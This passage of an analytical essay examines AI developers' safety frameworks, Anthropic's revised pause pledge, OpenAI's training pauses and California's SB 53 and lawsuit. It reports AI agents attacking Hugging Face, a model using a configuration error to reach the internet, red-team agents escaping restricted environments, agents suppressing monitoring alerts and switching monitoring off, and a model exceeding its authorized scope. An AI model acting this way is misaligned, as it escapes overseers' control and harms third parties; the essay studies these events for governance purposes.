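Version 3.0 commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has built or is about to build a "highly capable" model (roughly, one that could do or greatly speed up the work of a top research team) and clear evidence shows that no competitor will have one soon. The second is when strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk of catastrophe, in which case Anthropic has to match them. Neither commitment applies if a competitor is close behind and careless. Anthropic acknowledged that it would often lack the information to know which situation it was in.

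Anthropic's main reason was that the danger depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stops while the others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful company can no longer do research on the most advanced models. According to MarketNews' *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a machine-written summary of the company's announcement, Anthropic also said that its danger levels had proved vaguer than expected and that the requirements at the highest levels were almost impossible for one company to meet alone.

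The argument about rivals has some merit. A pause by one company might do little good if another released an equally dangerous model a month later. But every developer can make the same argument, and if they all act on it, nobody pauses. The argument also depends on Anthropic being more careful than its competitors, which Anthropic has a commercial interest in believing.

Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while others push ahead, "has not yet arisen", so it did not drop the promise in the middle of a pause. But the old policy was about to require more of the company. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had said that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had reached one of the danger levels for AI research. At that level, the old policy required a written case about the risk of models pursuing goals of their own, though not an automatic pause.

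Critics, including the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, saw the change as a retreat. In November 2026, the institute published a statement condemning Anthropic for racing to build AI that can improve itself. Its signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker and Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, alleged that Anthropic's leaders warned the public about uncontrollable systems while telling potential investors that self-improving AI was the company's competitive advantage. If he is right, the company gave different audiences different messages, like the politicians Brunsson described.

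Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued the same month that the AI industry should slow down but not halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He instead proposed laws that would include speed limits on AI that improves itself. He also wrote that if Anthropic ever stopped believing that AI could be built safely, "we would stop". Outsiders couldn't show that the company had broken this promise, because it depends entirely on what the company believes.

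### The first test of the new policy

Anthropic has continued to revise the policy, which had reached version 3.4 by July 2026. Some of the changes made it stricter. Version 3.2 let Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to help keep the company to its public mission, request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.1 made clear that Anthropic could still pause whenever it thought a pause appropriate, but did not restore its duty to do so.

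Techkoll, a Swedish news site, reports that by November 10 Anthropic had changed a filing for its stock market listing to say that it "has met" its danger level for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. An earlier version had said that the company might soon meet that level. Techkoll also says that the Financial Times reported, on the eve of the listing, that Anthropic had activated part of its safety policy. Both claims need confirmation because an AI wrote the Techkoll article, which an editor reviews.

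If they are accurate, Anthropic reached the level at about the most expensive moment to pause. At this level, Version 3.0 called for logs of all critical AI development work, ambitious security research and outside review of a risk report, among other measures, but reaching the level did not by itself require a pause. It also recommended that developers in general first make a strong argument that even top governments couldn't use or steal their models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic could therefore follow its own policy without meeting the standard it recommended for everyone.

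### OpenAI's way out

In April 2025, before it needed an exception, OpenAI adopted a clause that lets it adjust its safety requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the new framework had objected to the clause. OpenAI must stay more protective than the rival, but this requires little if the rival's safeguards are weak enough. If a competitor released a powerful hacking model with no safeguards, OpenAI could drop most of its own and still be more protective. The clause also rules out changes that would meaningfully increase the overall risk, but no outsider has to agree with OpenAI's assessment, so this would prevent such a cut only if OpenAI judged the risk honestly.

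OpenAI's clause is also stricter than Anthropic's version 3.0 when the facts are uncertain, as they usually are because companies hide much of their work from each other. OpenAI's original requirements stay in force until the company has confirmed that the risks have changed, whereas Anthropic's duty to delay begins only when there is clear or strong evidence about competitors.

OpenAI's explanation of its August 2026 pause did not mention the clause. At that point it was adding safeguards.

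### Did OpenAI's policy require the pauses?

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and gets rewards for good results. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold. It cited its models' attack on Hugging Face in July and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be at the Critical level in cybersecurity.

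OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, called for safeguards during the development of models at the Critical level, so the company had a policy reason to hold back work on Astra once it had evidence about that model. But the first restrictions came immediately after the attack, before OpenAI concluded on August 7 that Astra might be Critical. The company also extended its monitoring to less capable models, covering training and tests that used tools, and wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". The policy therefore seems to explain part of OpenAI's response, while the attack explains the timing and much of the rest.

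News reports weighted the two causes differently. Fortune (2026) presented the pause as following the attack, while according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI told reporters that the measures were not simply a reaction to it. A company has an obvious reason to prefer the second account, which makes the pause look like foresight.

OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. It estimated that monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. Some of the cost and delay came from catching up. OpenAI acknowledged that before the attack it had not monitored every run, in training or elsewhere, in which models could use tools.

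Some of the evidence from that summer is unfavorable. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained. The team's work included assessing whether models could cause catastrophes.

In a second incident, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, which led OpenAI to pause training of its most capable models in September. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found ways to escape, move between systems and reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed the flaws. It resumed training on October 1 after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

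OpenAI's written policy probably did not yet specify when training could restart. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, OpenAI argued that developers should have to document the safety of a major training run before continuing it, and said it was still working on a framework for this.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's security in a separate review earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its safeguards in actual use, but the two organizations had not verified this.

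OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope during internal tests. In November, OpenAI wrote that it held back models like this one when it needed more time to meet its safety standards, but it did not cite a rule that required it to do so. Exceeding instructions isn't one of the three dangers OpenAI's framework tracks, though it could make the safeguards on a model with strong hacking abilities inadequate. OpenAI may therefore have done more than its policy required.

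We also can't tell how much the decision cost. OpenAI had launched GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November, so it seems to have lost weeks of sales rather than a whole product line. A Critical rating also doesn't keep a model off the market. On November 5, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which it had rated Critical, to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

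### Is rewriting a promise better than ignoring it?

A company can close the gap between policy and practice by improving its practice or by lowering its policy. Anthropic openly lowered its policy in February 2026. Someone who reads version 3.0 of the policy will not expect the company to pause alone. An open revision therefore avoids hypocrisy, whereas a company that kept the old promise and planned to ignore it would mislead its readers.

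But the revision also removed wording that critics and employees could cite. The banks that signed the Equator Principles found it awkward not to improve because critics kept quoting their commitments, which Haack and colleagues called moral entrapment. Anthropic's critics can still quote the old policy, because the company keeps earlier versions on its website. They can say that Anthropic lowered its standards, but they can no longer say that it is breaking its current rules by refusing to pause. Anthropic's employees can report violations of the policy through a company process, but a concern that the company should have paused is now much harder to report as a violation.

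Anthropic applied stricter protections to Opus 4, and version 3.0 of its policy commits it to maintaining or improving them. The common objection that a promise was never binding if a company revises it whenever it becomes burdensome is therefore too harsh for the policy as a whole. The objection is stronger against the pledge to pause, which Anthropic held for more than two years without ever having to carry it out. The pledge may have earned the company trust during that time. Amodei wrote that many recruits had joined because of one responsible practice or another, although he did not say that the pledge was among them.

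Replacing the pledge with public goals gives critics something else to check. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reported that the company had met one goal in October 2026, almost three months early. The goal was to build an automated system that could find ways around the company's safeguards at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward program. This is a real technical result if the company's comparison was fair. But Anthropic chose the goal, was moderately confident from the start that it could reach it, and judged the result. Version 3.0 also provides for a yearly outside review, but of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". This fits Michael Power's account of auditing the system instead of the work.

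How hard it is to change a promise may matter as much as its wording. Anthropic's board must approve changes to the policy after consulting the trust, and the company must publish them by the day they take effect. Anthropic could therefore announce a weaker rule on the same day the old one would have forced it to stop. The company has said it will try not to lower its public goals merely because it can't reach them. It could make that statement more convincing by requiring several months' notice, or the trust's consent, before weakening a commitment.

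OpenAI's pauses were the opposite case, because the company did things that its written policy apparently did not require. In the smoke-free office without a sign, an employee who wants a colleague to stop smoking has no written rule to cite. Similarly, if another model escapes while a competitor is ahead, OpenAI could decide not to pause, and critics might struggle to find a written rule it had broken. In August the company promised to revise its framework to include the new safeguards. The revised text would bind OpenAI next time only if it specified what kind of incident stops training and what evidence allows training to restart.

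## Are AI safety policies becoming legally binding?

A large AI developer that ignores its own safety framework may now be breaking the law in California. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, but lets developers decide which tests to run and when to pause.

### What SB 53 requires

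California's legislature first passed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), it was meant to prevent catastrophic harm from the most powerful models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of experts for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended an approach based on "trust but verify". SB 53 is a much narrower bill meant to carry out those recommendations.

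The law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and puts heavier duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, according to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. A developer must publish a report on each such model before releasing it. Large developers must also disclose their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

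These reporting duties apply whatever a company has promised, but the duty to follow a framework depends on what the company wrote in it. A developer that promises to test its models every month violates its framework if it skips a month, but one that promises to test them "regularly" may not.

The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Axios reported in September 2026, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion. At that rate, OpenAI takes in $1 million about every seven and a half minutes ($70 billion ÷ 525,600 minutes ≈ $133,000 a minute). Several violations would cost more, and a ruling that OpenAI had broken a safety law might worry its customers, which could matter more to the company than the fine.

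SB 53 has already inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026). New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois will also require audits from 2028, which could make it harder for a company to publish a framework and then ignore it.

The European Union's AI Act has its own rules for general-purpose models, and a Code of Practice describes how developers can meet them. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* for both California and the EU, and it promises to assess the framework every year under both sets of rules. It also promises that if it finds it has not followed the EU code, it will draw up and carry out a plan to fix the failure, but it makes no such promise for California's rules.

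### Why does OpenAI have two frameworks?

OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, although it already had its Preparedness Framework. The two overlap but have different purposes.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Sets out OpenAI's own approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law | Explains how OpenAI meets its legal duties |
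| Dangers | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control |
| Danger levels | High and Critical | Tiers 1 to 3, except for manipulation |
| Status under SB 53 | Not the document OpenAI names as its legal framework | The document OpenAI names as its legal framework |

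OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of how it manages serious risks, and said the new document applies relevant parts of that approach to specific regulations. There are good reasons to keep the two documents separate. Regulators use their own definitions of catastrophe and computing thresholds, while researchers may want to change their tests without having to work out what the change means under EU law.

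The separation may also help OpenAI legally, because it could make a strict promise in the Preparedness Framework and a looser one in the document that SB 53 requires it to follow. It isn't clear that a court would accept this division, because OpenAI states in the SB 53 document that the two "together describe OpenAI's practices" and refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of who makes decisions.

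Much of the newer document's wording leaves OpenAI room to choose. The company estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and it "may" ask outside experts for advice. It promises not to release a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels, but it decides what is acceptable. The framework's risk assessments cover released models and, only "in some cases", models OpenAI uses internally. OpenAI can change the document and publish the changes up to 30 days later.

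### The missing risk tiers

The first public dispute over whether OpenAI had followed its framework began soon after SB 53 took effect. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Fortune (2026), the two sides disagreed about whether the model was autonomous enough to need extra safety measures. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, said OpenAI seemed to be calling its own criteria ambiguous, but they didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before releasing the model.

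In September the Midas Project made a new allegation, about OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that OpenAI had released three models since publishing the framework in May (a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra) but had not published a risk tier for any of them. The lack of a tier for loss of control (when people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model) was especially striking, given the attack on Hugging Face in July.

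OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied with SB 53. It said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices matched regulatory requirements. OpenAI had published assessments of GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under the older framework.

The strength of the allegation depends on what OpenAI promised. Nolan and Forlini describe the framework as committing the company to assign each new model a tier in all four categories of danger, but the document is less definite than that:

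- OpenAI says that it reviews the tiers for each category when it decides whether to accept a model's remaining risks. It doesn't say that it will publish them.
- It promises to document the results of its risk assessments in a report on each model, and to publish "details of these assessments" when a model launches.
- It has no tiers for harmful manipulation. It has three for loss of control, but calls them "exploratory" except where they concern AI that improves itself.

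OpenAI has a fairly good answer on cyberattacks. It publicly rated Astra "Critical" in cybersecurity, and the framework's Tier 3 describes much the same abilities, so readers can roughly place the model. They can't do this for loss of control, because the Preparedness Framework has no such category. OpenAI also says in the newer document that it currently estimates the severity and probability of loss-of-control risks, so the Midas Project can reasonably ask where the details are.

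OpenAI may have assigned loss-of-control tiers and kept them private, which would be a failure to report. If it never assigned any, this may be policy–practice decoupling, with a procedure that existed mainly for regulators to read about. Or OpenAI may have assessed the same risks in other terms and believe that this satisfies the law. The published reports don't show which of these happened, but a regulator with access to the company's records could probably find out.

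### California sues OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. The title page of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws, one on unfair competition and one on public nuisance. Neither the title page nor the introduction mentions SB 53, which would have been a natural basis for the case, and news reports describe claims only under the older laws.

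The state might still cite a breach of SB 53 in the case, because the unfair competition law covers unlawful business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones.

SB 53 may have been a poor fit for the attack on Hugging Face. The law deals with catastrophic risks, which OpenAI's framework describes as including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The framework also mostly covers released models, while the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental ones. These are guesses about the state's reasons, but the limits suggest that a company could follow its SB 53 framework exactly and still have this kind of accident.

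The state's first claim is that OpenAI misled the public by giving assurances about robust monitoring and secure test environments while it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". If a court agreed, it would be punishing OpenAI for something close to policy–practice decoupling, whether or not SB 53 required the policy.

Some evidence supports this claim. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that, after the attack, OpenAI admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. The Frontier Governance Framework, published less than two months earlier, describes OpenAI's environments as "continuously monitored" and its models as running in sandboxes that restrict outgoing connections by default. OpenAI could answer that these statements were about security for its models in general and that having a sandbox is different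 from guaranteeing that nothing will escape it.

The second claim, public nuisance, doesn't depend on what OpenAI promised, so a developer that had published nothing about safety could face the same claim. A public nuisance affects a community or a considerable number of people. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), California argues that the possible harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value.

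In the complaint, the state says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times in tests. IBTimes UK points out that OpenAI reported these incidents itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The number alone doesn't show how serious the incidents were. The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation by answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

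California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money it obtained unfairly and give up profits from any misconduct. It also wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two named defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. At a combined $5,000 per violation, the state would have to prove 200 violations to match the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53. The total would depend heavily on how the court counted violations. A court order could matter more than the penalties, because it might set rules for testing that OpenAI couldn't rewrite.

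OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit seemed to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab had found. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed similar incidents. This may be a good argument against blaming OpenAI alone, but it doesn't answer the charge that OpenAI's statements were misleading. Pusateri also told reporters that the company had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) noted that OpenAI had called the attack a "warning shot".

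These are allegations, and IBTimes UK reported just after the filing that no court had ruled on them.

The suit could also affect how much companies disclose. Bonta's evidence includes OpenAI's own October report that some agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. A lawyer at another AI company might now advise against publishing such a report. California can reply that it is also suing over what OpenAI withheld. Still, the court could encourage openness by being more lenient about problems OpenAI disclosed promptly than about those it hid, much as the US Environmental Protection Agency does in its self-audit program.

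### Who would check what companies do?

Outsiders can more easily notice that a company hasn't published a framework than that it has skipped a test. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation warned in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without a strong requirement for outside verification, California might enforce SB 53 only in fairly egregious cases. It quoted the state's expert report, which cited the tobacco industry as evidence that transparency isn't enough.

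People have proposed or promised several kinds of check. The table shows what each would examine.

| Check | What it would examine | Documents or conduct? |
|---|---|---|
| Published model reports | The company's own account of its tests | Documents |
| Third-party compliance review | Whether staff followed the company's procedures | Mostly documents, unless reviewers watch or repeat the tests |
| Embedded evaluators | Work inside the company as it happens | Conduct, if they have enough access |
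| Incident reports to the government | What went wrong and how the company responded | Conduct, as the company describes it |

A compliance review could be useful even if it examined only documents. A reviewer could check OpenAI's internal records on Astra to see whether anyone had assigned a loss-of-control tier, which would settle much of the dispute with the Midas Project. But the review wouldn't show whether the tier was right. The yearly outside review in Anthropic's revised policy has the same limitation, and Illinois' audits could too, depending on what auditors have to examine. Who chooses and pays the reviewer also matters, as it did for the factories in Gujarat.

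Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company. Dario Amodei committed Anthropic in September 2026 to having them, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the commitment. An embedded evaluator could notice in June that nobody was monitoring a set of training runs, which an outside reviewer might not read about until the autumn, after an attack.

To be effective, an evaluator needs access to the runs, permission to report findings to someone outside the company, and a job that doesn't depend on the company's goodwill. Evaluators who spend every day with a company's researchers may also come to share their view of a launch date. These commitments are voluntary, like the agreement on responsible development that major AI companies signed with the White House, which NPR describes as nonbinding.

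The Carnegie report, published a week before California sued, is meant to help officials implement SB 53 and similar laws. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues see the law partly as a way to gather evidence. Governments don't yet know enough to write good detailed rules, but waiting may leave the public unprotected. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own safety practices and requires them to disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims.

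The report calls on California to do three more things. The first is to strengthen the state's "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", meaning the people and organizations able to test models and judge companies' claims. This could lead to checks on companies' conduct if evaluators can run their own tests, but experts who only read company reports would mostly check documents.

The second is to make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Incident reports are closer to evidence of conduct than a framework is, because they describe what a model did. But a company can report only what it notices. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. A reporting rule would not have informed the government any sooner unless OpenAI had also been monitoring those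 agents properly.

The third is to prepare for AI that does AI research by itself. This concerns what future rules should cover. Officials would still have to decide whether to check a company's plans for such systems or the systems themselves.

Since finishing their work on the report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. Such moves are common in a small field, but readers may want to know about them.

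### Does the law reward vague promises?

Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan and Forlini that under SB 53 it is "totally up to" AI companies "to choose what the rules are". This gives companies a reason to write fewer rules, since they have to follow the ones they write.

Suppose one developer promises to have outsiders test every model for 30 days before release, and another promises to consult outsiders "where appropriate". If both release a model after ten days of outside testing, the first has broken its framework and may have to pay up to $1 million, while the second has complied with its own. The first developer's lawyers will probably suggest adopting the vaguer wording the next year.

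It is too early to say whether SB 53 has made frameworks vaguer. Stelling and colleagues found many phrases like "as appropriate" in frameworks published before the law took effect, so vagueness also has other causes. If the $1 million penalty is too small to make a company follow an inconvenient promise, it is probably too small to make the company reword the promise more vaguely, although lawyers tend to dislike any avoidable violation.

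The state could reduce the incentive to be vague by setting a minimum level of detail. For example, it could require every report on a new model to give a rating for each danger in the company's framework, the date of each test and the name of whoever approved the release. A company with a vague framework would then have to report as much as one with a precise framework. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues think the level of detail in frameworks is among the choices California has to make early. Rules can also be too detailed, since one that requires today's tests may keep developers running them after better ones exist.

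Courts could make the problem worse if judges defer to companies' own procedures, as Edelman found some did in discrimination cases. If most developers promise to assess loss of control "where practicable", a judge may treat that as the standard of care, even though the companies chose the phrase.

California's deception claim puts some pressure in the other direction. A cautious framework doesn't protect a company that makes confident safety claims in a blog post, because the unfair competition law can apply to both. But the company could respond by making fewer claims anywhere, like the firms that kept quiet about their environmental certificates.

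OpenAI would find it harder to avoid the nuisance claim by changing a document, because the claim concerns the testing and the risk to the public. But a court usually hears such a case only after something has gone wrong. It then has to decide, without a detailed public standard, how carefully OpenAI should have tested its models.
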